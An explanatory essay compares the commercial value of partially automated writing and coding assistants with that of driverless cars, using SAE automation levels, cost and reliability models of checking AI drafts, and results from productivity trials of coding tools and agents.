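# The value of partial automation: writing and coding assistants compared with driverless cars

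## The contrast between AI assistants and driverless cars

In partial automation, a machine does part of a task and a person does or checks the rest. Its commercial value varies greatly with the task. Language models, which produce text and computer code on request, found paying users while they still made frequent mistakes. Driverless car companies began earlier and spent heavily, but for years they earned very little from passengers. One explanation is that an unfinished writing tool is useful because a person can check its output, whereas an unfinished driverless car still needs its driver.

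### Two products on sale in the same week

On 21 June 2022, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, put its assistant Copilot on general sale at $10 a month (GitHub, 2022). Copilot suggests the next lines of a program as the programmer types. Silicon Republic's *GitHub’s code-writing AI is now available for all developers* (2022) reports that more than 1.2 million developers had used it during a year of free preview. Thurrott's *GitHub Copilot is Now Generally Available* says GitHub still advised customers to test the code, which might not always be perfect.

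The next evening Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began charging the public for driverless rides in San Francisco, as Wessling reported in *Cruise hits milestone by charging for robotaxis rides in SF* (2022). Cruise's cars were robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver within set areas and conditions. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Cruise to run 30 cars on selected streets from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour and never in heavy rain, fog or smoke. The service area covered about a third of the city and excluded downtown, according to Axios' *Cruise's robotaxis can charge you for rides now* (2022).

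Waymo, which grew out of a project that Google began in 2009, had by then run a robotaxi service in the Phoenix suburbs for a year and a half. Only in December 2022 did Waymo (2022) start inviting members of the general public to ride in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel. Its volumes were small. In early 2025 the company reached 200,000 paid rides a week, twenty times the level of two years before, according to Chamber Business News' *Waymo reaches new paid rides milestone*, which implies roughly 10,000 a week in early 2023. (The service has grown a great deal since: Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) counts more than 14 million trips in that year.)

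In October 2022, Oreskovic's *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (2022) cited an examination of 14 autonomous-technology companies that had recently gone public, whose market values had fallen by 81% on average. The same newsletter reported that Jasper, a company less than two years old that sold AI-written marketing copy, had raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Eight days later, Ford announced the closure of Argo AI, the driverless-car developer it owned with Volkswagen. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, put the industry's total investment at more than $100 billion and, as quoted in CUNY's *Ford moves ahead with aggressive electric vehicle goals* (2022), said that "no one has a profitable business model at scale". Ford moved its effort to driver-assistance systems that a person must monitor, citing customers' enthusiasm for them as a reason, according to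 CBS News' *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss*.

### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

Engineers and regulators sort driving automation into six levels. The current definitions are in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, a professional association of engineers. The levels differ mostly in whether a person or the system does each of three jobs: moving the car, watching the road, and taking over when the system cannot continue.

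| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | No set limits |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system, one job each | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | Person in the car or at a remote station, on request | Set conditions |
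| 4: High automation | System | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, is a Level 1 feature. A car that also keeps itself in its lane is at Level 2, or supervised driving, where the system steers and controls speed but a person must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must take back control when the system prompts them to, which is called a handoff. A typical Level 3 feature drives in slow, stop-and-go freeway traffic. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, nobody has to take over. If something fails, the car brings itself to a safe stop, even if its only occupant is asleep.

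The person's workload does not fall evenly as the level of automation rises. Under the plain-language reading in *Driving Automation Definitions*, anyone who has to pay attention is still driving, even while the car steers and brakes. Levels 1 and 2 therefore still need a full-time driver. At Level 3, the person can pay less attention but must stay awake and ready to take over. Only at Level 4 can a taxi company send out a car without a driver.

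The levels describe the roles of driver and machine, but people can easily mistake them for a scale of skill. A manufacturer assigns a level based on what it designed the feature to do, and a driver who neglects the road under cruise control is still the driver. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades because their surroundings are simple. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it acts only for a moment, without changing the driver's role. *Unsafe At Any Level*, an article by human-automation interaction researchers in Communications of the ACM, makes a deeper criticism. It argues that the levels list what the machine does on the assumption that a person can do the rest, without considering whether the remaining tasks make a job that people can do.

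### Four ways to divide the work

The SAE levels fit cars but do not carry over well to writing or programming. Comparing these fields requires a more general description of how a person and a machine split a task, which they can do in at least four ways.

A task can be divided by stage, with the machine drafting and a person then checking. In *Generative AI*, a post from late 2022, the economics blogger Noah and the pseudonymous AI researcher roon call this the "sandwich" workflow, in which a person writes a request, the model offers several options, and the person picks one and edits it. One of their main examples was Copilot, whose first attempt often contained errors but was nearly always good enough for a programmer to fix. Driving has no close counterpart, because a car cannot propose a lane change and wait for approval. A navigation app proposes a route that the driver can accept or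 ignore, but SAE International does not count strategic decisions, such as choosing a destination, as part of the driving task.

In supervised driving, the car drives continuously while a person watches and intervenes. Programmers sometimes work this way with a coding agent, a language model that can carry out a whole programming task, including running tools and tests, before a person looks at the result. A programmer can follow the agent's commands as they run and stop it before it deletes the wrong files. If the agent is working on a copy, the programmer can instead leave and review the changes afterwards, whereas a driver has to supervise the car as it moves.

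When work is divided by case, the machine handles the easy cases and passes on the rest. A customer-service model can answer routine questions and forward unusual ones to staff. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier theoretical work which found that the best policy sends cases to the machine when its prediction is confident and to people when it is uncertain. Once a firm has sorted its cases this way, also showing people the machine's predictions adds little, partly because they make less effort when they see a confident one. In driving, the equivalent is remote assistance, in which staff outside the car advise or direct it when it is uncertain. SAE added the term to its standard in 2021, and an interviewee in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) counted it, along with remote driving, among the more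 important changes.

Cruise's permit divides driving by place. The machine does the whole job, but only on certain streets, at certain hours and in certain weather, and people drive everywhere else. Software permissions are loosely similar. For example, a company may let a coding agent change its test files but keep it out of the payment system.

Real products combine these arrangements (a robotaxi service usually divides the work both by place and by case), but each has its own requirement. Drafting and checking works only if the output isn't needed immediately. Live supervision takes up the person's time for as long as the machine runs. Sorting by case depends on the machine detecting cases it can't handle. Dividing by place requires a machine good enough to work without a person anywhere inside the mapped boundary.

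### The argument in five premises

Reliability here means the share of attempts, or of miles driven, without a failure that matters. A task is threshold-valued if a system that does it is worth little until its reliability passes a high level, and a lot after that.

1. A person can check a draft of text or code before it takes effect.
2. Checking a draft often costs less than doing the work by hand.
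3. Supervised driving frees none of the driver's time, and people supervise badly.
4. A robotaxi's main saving comes only when the driver leaves the car.
5. Sales therefore follow capability early in text and code, and late in driving.

**Conclusion:** products and revenue are a poor gauge of progress on threshold-valued tasks.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) observe that the first widely adopted AI systems clustered in chat, images and short pieces of code, and they attribute this to how quickly a person can verify the output, often in seconds. A mistake in these settings wastes a little of the user's time. The model's break-even reliability, which is how often it must be right for the user to save time overall, depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work.

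The argument about supervision draws on research that began with studies of radar operators in the 1940s, according to *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review by psychologists at Tufts University. People who watch for rare events get worse at noticing them, and most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes. Supervised driving on a quiet highway also requires people to watch for rare events.

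The premise about the driver's wage is easiest to see in automated taxis with a safety driver, an employee who sits in the vehicle ready to take over. CPUC (2022) authorised Cruise and Waymo to collect fares in such cars in February 2022, before California permitted Cruise's driverless service. A company running these taxis pays for both the automation and the driver. To drop the driver, it has to meet a demanding safety standard. Steven Shladover, a transport engineer, reports in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that human drivers in the United States have one injury-causing crash in about 61,000 hours of driving and one fatal crash in about 3.6 million hours, or 411 years of nonstop driving.

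The five premises explain the contrast more by timing than by stakes. An error in a draft contract could ruin somebody, but the draft is still worth having if a lawyer reads it before anyone signs. The stakes also matter, because they determine how high the threshold is. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* notes that a language model may give its user nonsense, while a self-driving car can kill.

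A model from Li and colleagues helps to show what is special about driving. In slightly simplified form, a firm that adopts AI for a task pays

total cost = W × (1 − δ × r(a)) + κ(a)

where W is the wage bill for doing the task by hand, δ is the share of the work that the technology could in principle take over, a is the system's accuracy, r(a) is the fraction of that share which the system actually saves, and κ(a) is the cost of the system. Both r and κ rise with accuracy, but κ rises ever more steeply, because near-perfect accuracy costs far more than good accuracy. The cheapest choice is therefore often a fairly good system with people doing the remainder.

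Suppose that W is $100, that δ is 1, and that a fairly good system costs $20. If the system saves 60% of the labour in a writing task, the total falls from $100 to $60. If the premises about driving hold, a system of the same price and accuracy in a taxi raises the total to $120, because r(a) stays at zero for as long as somebody must remain at the wheel. The taxi firm therefore has to pay for the steep part of the cost curve before it saves any wages.

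This is also why revenue would be a misleading measure of progress. If a developer's cars improved tenfold, from one serious failure in 600 hours to one in 6,000, they would still fail about ten times as often as human drivers have injury crashes. The developer would still have to pay safety drivers, and its accounts would not show the improvement. A coding assistant whose error rate fell by the same factor would save its users time on the day of its release.

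## How value depends on reliability

The earlier comparison of a writing task with a taxi assumed that a fairly good system saved 60% of the writer's labour and none of the driver's. A simple model of checking explains such figures. Its only inputs are the time checking takes, the share of bad drafts the checker catches, and the harm caused by those the checker misses.

### The saving from a checked draft

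Suppose that a task takes t minutes by hand. With a machine, a person spends k minutes prompting it and checking the draft, which is good with probability p. The person catches a share d of the bad drafts and redoes those tasks by hand. A missed error costs L minutes later on, for whoever has to deal with it. The average net saving per task is then

S = t − k − (1 − p) × [d × t + (1 − d) × L]

If the checker catches every bad draft, d is 1 and the formula simplifies to S = p × t − k. The saving is positive when p is greater than k/t, the break-even reliability. A task that takes an hour by hand and 15 minutes to prompt and check breaks even at 25%, so a machine that is usually wrong can still save time.

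Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI made this calculation for 220 professional tasks in *GDPval* (2025). Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, so the break-even reliability was about 27%. GPT-4o's work beat the human expert's 12.5% of the time, and an expert who tried it first would have worked at 0.87 times the normal speed. The speed would have been 1.02 times normal with o4-mini, which won 29.1% of comparisons, and 1.12 times normal with GPT-5, which won 39%. As the formula predicts, only the two models above the break-even point would have saved time, though newer models have since replaced all three.

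These speeds are estimates, since nobody timed experts working with the models. They may be too low, because a draft counted as good only if a grader preferred it to the expert's own work. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing drafts, they most often called them acceptable but weaker. They also judged about 3% of the losing drafts catastrophic, and the calculation leaves out the harm such mistakes would cause. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a model of AI adoption for information systems and security teams, also accounts for verifying and reworking errors but assumes the finished work matches human quality.

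When the machine fails, the person can ask it to try again instead of redoing the task themselves. If the attempts are independent and the person keeps going until one succeeds, the average time is k/p, which gives the same break-even reliability. Retrying increases the time saved above that reliability and the time lost below it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that repeated attempts raise the speed with GPT-5 from 1.12 to 1.39 times normal and cut the speed with GPT-4o from 0.87 to 0.46.

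Whether the machine saves time can depend on how much time a missed error wastes. With t = 60, k = 15, p = 0.7 and d = 0.9, the machine saves 25.2 minutes per task if a missed error wastes two hours (L = 120). If a missed error wastes 5,000 minutes, or about two working weeks, the machine loses 121.2 minutes per task, even though the drafts and the checking are just as good. The reliability needed to break even rises from 32% to 92%.

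The table gives the minutes saved per task at several levels of reliability. The last column is for drafts that nobody checks, and it leaves out the short time spent on prompting.

| Reliability | Checked, L = 120 | Checked, L = 5,000 | Unchecked, L = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25.2 | −121.2 | −1,440 |
| 90% | 38.4 | −10.4 | −440 |
| 99% | 44.3 | 39.5 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 55 |

Without a check, the saving is t − (1 − p) × L. It is positive only if the error rate, 1 − p, is below t/L, which is 1.2% here.

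### How much checking is worthwhile

The example fixes the time spent on checking, but a sensible person would check more carefully when mistakes do more harm. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. If κ is 5 minutes, catching 90% of errors takes about 11.5 minutes, which would leave 3.5 of the 15 minutes above for prompting.

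The best checking time in Lijo's model is κ × ln(q/q†), where q is the model's error rate and q† is the rate below which checking no longer pays. This cut-off equals κ divided by the difference between the cost of a missed error and the cost of repairing a caught one. In the example with L = 5,000, the cut-off is about 0.1%, and the best checking time is about 28 minutes. Checking for that long turns the loss of 121 minutes into a gain of about 5, and it lowers the break-even reliability from 92% to about 63%. So a low-reliability system can be worth using even when errors are expensive, provided that a person can reliably find them. (The search formula is generous here, because it implies that a patient checker eventually finds every error.)

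Lijo concludes that a better model makes work faster but not more accurate, as long as checking is worthwhile. A person who knows the model's error rate checks a better model's work less, so the finished work has the same rate of errors however good the model is. Each tenfold cut in the model's error rate saves the same amount of checking time, about 11.5 minutes when κ is 5. If somebody reviews every draft, the work can go at most t/k times as fast, which Lijo puts at 3.6 times for GPT-5 on the GDPval tasks.

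To go faster than that, people have to stop checking, and they need evidence to do so safely. Lijo calculates that it takes about 3/q† consecutive error-free audited drafts to show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below q†. For the expensive task above, that is nearly 3,000 drafts.

People may stop checking much sooner, either because they overrate the model or because someone else bears the consequences of the mistakes. Lijo tested the effect of overrating a model by having an AI reviewer check short financial briefs, each containing nine figures. The true error rate was 30%. When told it was 3%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures per brief than when told the correct rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The reviewer was a single AI model with the costs written into its instructions, so the result is weak evidence about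 people.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that skipping checks can be rational for the worker but bad for the employer. In its model, a worker decides how often to delegate a task to AI and how hard to check the result. If a check reveals an error, the worker redoes the task, and a missed error causes a loss. Because the payoff is proportional to the share of work delegated, the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A small difference in the worker's ability to check can therefore shift the best choice abruptly between manual work, checked delegation and unchecked delegation.

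The employer may lose more from a missed error than the worker does. Suppose the hour-long task has a reliability of 75%, and that each missed error loses the worker 60 minutes and the employer 5,000. Repairing an error also takes the worker an hour, so the worker has no reason to look for one. On average, submitting every draft unchecked saves the worker 45 minutes per task and loses the employer 1,190. Huang and colleagues find that a better AI system can make this problem worse, because some workers who would otherwise have done the job themselves may delegate it. Catalini and colleagues expect similar pressure across the economy, because the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of verifying it.

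### Checking once or watching throughout

A person does not always have to check every step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps, in which AI can complete several in a row before a person checks the final result. Such a chain succeeds only if every step does. Its expected time is the time for one round of prompting and checking, divided by the product of the steps' success rates.

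In one of their examples, three steps would take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time, and AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If each step is judged separately, only the last is worth giving to AI, and the job takes 35.4 units. If AI attempts all three and a person spends 4 units on each round of prompting and checking, the expected total is 15.6 units, less than half as long, even though AI fails at the middle step 70% of the time and often has to start again.

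The example assumes that a final check reveals mistakes made at any step and takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one. Demirer and colleagues note that the logic would not change if each step added a little time to the check. A large increase would change it, and long programs are usually harder to review than short ones. Still, the model helps explain the appeal of coding agents, which can carry out many steps between human checks.

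In supervised driving, the checking gets longer with the task. The driver has to watch for the whole trip, so k equals t, and the saving formula becomes

S = −(1 − p) × [d × t + (1 − d) × L]

This is zero if the system is perfect and negative otherwise. A driver who catches a failure takes the wheel and does not have to repeat the trip, so the bracket overstates the time lost to a caught failure. But t and k still cancel, so the driver saves no time at any level of reliability.

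A manufacturer can still sell comfort or safety. Watching may be less tiring than steering, and the formula values a minute of each equally. It also assumes that work done by hand is free of errors, which is untrue of driving. If a driver alone has a serious failure on a share h of trips, and taking over costs no time, the benefit of supervised driving is

S = [h − (1 − p) × (1 − d)] × L

Partly automating driving has positive value if the driver and the system together have fewer failures than the driver would have alone. That depends on d, the share of the system's failures that the driver catches. Vigilance research on radar operators suggests that people are poor at this kind of monitoring.

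### Which tasks are threshold-valued

The model allows a more exact definition of a threshold-valued task. Let v(p) be the saving from the best available way of using a system with reliability p. It is never negative, because people can go on doing the work by hand. A task is threshold-valued if there is some reliability p*, of 95% or higher, that meets two conditions:

- Below p*, v(p) is less than a tenth of v(1), the saving from a perfect system.
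- Once the failure rate is a tenth of its level at p*, v(p) is more than half of v(1).

A tenfold cut in the failure rate is called a nine, because it adds a nine to the success rate, as in the step from 99% to 99.9%. A threshold-valued task goes from nearly worthless to mostly valuable when reliability improves by about one nine. The exact cut-offs are conventions, and slightly different ones would work equally well.

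The hour-long task with serious errors meets the definition if nobody can check the draft. A perfect system would save 60 minutes, but the saving stays below 6 minutes until reliability reaches 98.9%. Cutting the error rate by another factor of ten raises the saving to about 55 minutes. If a person can check the draft, the same task doesn't meet the definition, because even the fixed 15-minute routine saves 17 minutes at a reliability of 95%. Serious errors raise the threshold, but checking can remove it. In taxi driving, errors are serious and no form of checking saves the driver's time.

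This definition does not specify what counts as a failure. For example, two driverless taxis might each be unable to complete 1% of trips. The first fails without warning, while the second can detect before it sets off which trips it cannot make. An average trip takes 20 minutes of a driver's time, and a failure on the road is as bad as losing 10,000 minutes of that time, or about a month's work.

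Without a driver, the first taxi saves 20 minutes per trip but loses an average of 100 minutes per trip to failures. The company has to keep a driver in it on every trip, because any trip might fail. The second taxi rejects one trip in a hundred, and the company sends a human driver instead. It saves an average of 19.8 minutes per trip, though the company has to pay to keep a few drivers available. The second taxi is therefore nearly as valuable as a perfect one, while the first is worthless as a driverless vehicle, even though the two are equally reliable over all trips.

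In the definition, p should therefore be the reliability on the cases that the system accepts. By that measure, the first taxi is 99% reliable and the second is 100% reliable. With these figures, a taxi breaks even if it detects about 80% of its bad trips in advance. A false alarm wastes much less time than a missed bad trip, since a taxi that detected every bad trip but also refused half of the good ones would still save 9.9 minutes per trip.

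Some problems appear only once the car is moving, so a real taxi also has to detect them during the trip and stop safely. Even so, a developer can cross the threshold by making the system better at detecting situations it can't handle, without making it better at driving.

### Why a firm might automate only part of a task

Checking can make an imperfect system worth using, but a firm might also be able to pay for a better one. In the cost model from Li and colleagues, near-perfect accuracy is so expensive that the better system is often not worth buying. They estimated the cost of accuracy from experiments in which they further trained an image-recognition model, using 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories. Their medium system used four times as many images as the small one, five times as many training steps and a model twenty times as large. Moving from the small system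 to the medium one raised the share of labour saved from 80% to 91% for a task with two categories, and from 35% to 75% for a task with 500.

To convert accuracy into labour saved, they use entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the right answer. Suppose that a worker has to sort an image into one of 16 equally likely categories. That takes four yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the possibilities. If the system narrows the choice to two categories, one question is left and the system has done three quarters of the work. The general formula is

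r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

where H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is what remains after the system's answer, and H_req is what would remain after a typical worker's answer. The third term is there because workers also make mistakes. If the system does as well as the worker, r is 1 and the visual part of the task is fully automated. Li and colleagues support the link between uncertainty and working time with psychological experiments from the 1950s, in which people's reaction times rose in proportion to the entropy of the choice.

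Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual-judgement tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. In 2023 they asked 3,778 people who said they knew the relevant occupations how often workers make mistakes. They used GPT-4o to estimate how many decisions and categories each task involves, and five researchers reviewed its answers. They then used wage and firm-size statistics to estimate where automation would be cheaper than labour.

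If every firm has to build its own systems, automation is worthwhile for tasks that make up 10.8% of the pay for visual work. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. From these results, Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is "often the economically rational long-run outcome, not merely a transitional phase".

Their other results make this conclusion doubtful. If firms in the same narrow industry share systems, the share of pay worth automating rises to 96.7%. With a single system for the whole economy, it reaches 99.6%, of which full automation accounts for 95.8 percentage points. Even where partial automation is the best choice at the industry level, the system does 93.4% of the visual work on average.

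Fixed costs explain most of the difference. In the model, the engineers who build a system and maintain it for five years cost about $3.5 million, a figure based on a single IBM forecasting project. Few firms spend enough on one visual task to recover that much, and in the firm-level results more than 99.99% of firms automate nothing. The rising cost of accuracy still affects whether a firm automates a task partly or fully, but sharing the system among firms largely overcomes that cost. Language models are closer to a shared system, since companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell the same models to customers across industries.

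The case for lasting partial automation is stronger for whole jobs than for single tasks. Li and colleagues treat the economy-wide figure as an upper bound, and firms may do the same task in different ways. People would keep the parts of their jobs that don't depend on vision, so even economy-wide systems would replace work that earns less than 4% of all US pay. Some difficult tasks also remain partly manual in the model. In the industry-level results, the model automates nearly all of the visual work of airport security screeners, who sort images into a few categories, but less than half of that of zoologists, who may have to tell more than 250 species apart.

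It is unclear how far the results apply beyond computer vision. Entropy is easy to calculate when a worker chooses from a fixed list, but writing a legal brief or a computer program involves no such list. A general-purpose language model also may not need a separate engineering team for each task. Li and colleagues still expect the same pattern because language models, too, show diminishing returns to data and computing power. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) assumes, without measuring it, a similar cost curve for language models, in which the cost of each further cut in the rate of invented answers rises without limit as the rate approaches zero.

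The entropy formula also doesn't account for review or missed errors, because it treats AI and human labour as perfect substitutes. Narrowing 16 categories to two saves three quarters of the work only if the worker trusts that the right answer is one of the two. A worker who still has to consider all 16 saves nothing. The same is true of a driver supervising an automated car, which is why r is zero in the taxi example.

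## Checking drafts of text and code

For many writing and coding tasks, trials with real users support the first two premises, that people can check a draft before it takes effect and that checking often takes little effort. But in some of the trials, people worked more slowly with a tool they thought was helping, or barely checked its output.

### What makes a draft cheap to check

A draft has no effect until somebody sends, publishes or runs it. The person checking it can stop to look something up or leave it until the next day. Nobody has to watch the machine write, so the time spent checking depends on the draft, not on how long the machine took to write it.

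Programmers can also undo a change after accepting it. They usually keep their work in a version-control system, which records each set of changes as a commit that they can later reverse. On a shared project, a programmer works on a separate branch and then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes before they are merged into the main program. If a mistake still gets through, programmers can limit the harm by restoring the earlier version.

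The person who requested the draft can compare it with what they wanted. Editing software helps by highlighting the lines the machine added or removed. But some faults are much easier to see than others. A manager can tell at a glance that a letter is too blunt, but a lawyer can't tell from the page whether a cited case exists.

Code has a further advantage because programmers can test it with short programs that supply inputs and compare the results with the right answers. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, the programmer Willison (2026) argues that code is easier for AI agents than almost any other problem because it generally either works or doesn't. He finds it much harder to tell whether a model has done a good job on an essay or a lawsuit.

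The user also decides when to use the model. A programmer who expects it to fail at a task can do that task by hand, so its success rate on the tasks it is given may be well above its average across all tasks. This only helps users who can predict where the model will fail.

All of these properties depend on how people set the system up. An agent with permission to send emails can send one before anyone has read it, and the user may be unable to recall it.

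### The autonomy slider

In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy described work with language models as a loop in which the model generates and a person verifies. He had spent five years at Tesla, working on its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He suggested two ways to speed up the loop. Software can make checking easier, for example by displaying changes visually instead of in text. Users can also keep the AI "on the leash" by making precise requests for small changes. A model can produce 1,000 lines of code almost instantly, but Karpathy still had to check them for bugs and security problems.

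He called the user's control over the size of each step an "autonomy slider". In Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, a programmer can accept a suggested completion, have the model rewrite a selected passage, or let it change a whole file or the entire project. The search service Perplexity offers a quick search, a longer one, or a research task that takes about ten minutes.

A simple model shows how the best setting depends on reliability. Suppose that a programmer requests n lines at a time, reads them all, and asks again if any line is wrong. If each line is wrong with probability e, the average time per accepted line is

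(f + c × n) / (n × (1 − e)^n)

where f is the time spent on each request and c is the time needed to read a line. With f at 2 minutes and c at 3 seconds, the best settings are as follows.

| Error rate | Best size of request | Time per accepted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 line in 100 | about 46 lines | 8.9 seconds |
| 1 line in 1,000 | about 180 lines | 4.4 seconds |
| 1 line in 10,000 | about 610 lines | 3.4 seconds |

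A more reliable model therefore justifies larger requests. But the time can never fall below 3 seconds per line while the programmer reads everything, and the last tenfold improvement saves only one second. (The model assumes that the programmer notices every error, which is generous.)

Karpathy also applied the slider to Autopilot, which took over more of the driving during his years at Tesla. The comparison is only partly right, because a car cannot wait for approval, as Cursor does at every setting. Karpathy also used driving as a warning. In 2013 he rode in an early Waymo car that completed a 30-minute trip without intervention, yet 12 years later engineers were still working on the problem. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, records his explanation as a programmer's joke, "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()", meaning that a product has to work every time, not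 just once as in a demonstration. A drafting tool is an exception, because its user can discard the bad drafts.

### Early trials of writing and coding tools

In May and June 2022, just before Copilot went on general sale, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Among the programmers who finished, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took (95% confidence interval: 21% to 89%).

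The task suited the tool because checking a program took very little effort. It came with 12 tests, which participants could run as often as they liked, and a program counted as finished once it passed them all. Nobody assessed the quality of the code in any other way. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

Later trials found smaller effects. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) describes a randomised trial at Google in which developers with AI were about 21% faster. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, which gave code completion to randomly selected developers doing their ordinary work. Across all 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, but the standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

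The best-known early trial of AI-assisted writing is Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In early 2023 they gave 453 professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, short assignments such as press releases and delicate emails. Half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Those with access took about 16 minutes, compared with 27 for the others, and evaluators who didn't know who had used it rated their work 18% higher. The assignments did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, so the trial left out the kind of checking that takes longest.

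None of these experiments measured how long people spent checking. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) measured this for 21 programmers, who completed a short task with Copilot, then watched a recording of their screen and labeled what they had been doing at each moment. On average, they spent 22.4% of the session thinking about and verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. About half of their time went to activities that existed only because of Copilot, such as checking, editing and waiting for its suggestions. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether this time was well spent.

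### Experienced programmers and coding agents

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a harder test in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks that their projects needed, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. When allowed AI, the programmers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

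The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to take 24% less time, and afterwards they believed they had taken 20% less. The earlier definition of a threshold-valued task assumed that a tool's value is never negative, because people can go on working by hand. The programmers could ignore the AI, but they misjudged when it was helping.

The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's attempts, and three quarters of them said they read every line it wrote. In the screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so this review took about 11% of the original time and explains only part of the slowdown. They also spent time on prompts, waiting, and failed attempts. One programmer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the changes and solving it himself.

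METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates of time saved unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Others ran several agents at once and struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

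People's own estimates are larger. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, though the reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the first trial in mind.

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports the first controlled study of programmers working with coding agents. The participants, who regularly used an assistant that offers chat and completions, needed less effort with an agent and finished some tasks that they might not have managed otherwise. The researchers warned that users may not adequately understand what an agent does.

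In March 2026 Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, began a trial with social scientists who had not yet adopted such tools. According to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), 400 of them, chosen at random, received two months of free access. Six months after the trial began, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to some.

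Two larger studies were not randomised. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three work, as the company introduced Claude Code and a similar agent of its own. They estimate that engineers who adopted either agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. These engineers already had access to Copilot, so the figure measures what the agents added to older tools.

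*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared three generations of AI coding tools using data on more than 100,000 programmers. It matched each adopter with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Code completion raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

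### Why the results differ

The randomised trials differ in almost every respect.

| Trial | Tool | People and work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Code completion, 2022 | 95 freelancers writing one new program | 56% less time |
| Noy and Zhang | Chatbot, 2023 | 453 professionals doing short writing tasks | 40% less time |
| *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* | Code completion | 4,867 company developers doing their own work | 26% more tasks |
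| Becker and colleagues | Chat and agents, early 2025 | 16 experts on large projects they knew well | 19% more time |
| METR | Agents, from August 2025 | 57 open-source developers on their own projects | 4% to 18% less time, both uncertain |
| Anthropic | Agents, 2026 | Social scientists, 400 of them with free access | 14% more projects, no more papers |

One difference is that the freelancers wrote a small program from scratch and succeeded if it passed its tests, while the experts in METR's first trial worked on projects averaging more than a million lines of code. Reviewers on those projects also cared about documentation, style and unwritten conventions. One of the experts explained that a particular line had to stay in the program to keep it compatible with older data, and that the model lacked this information.

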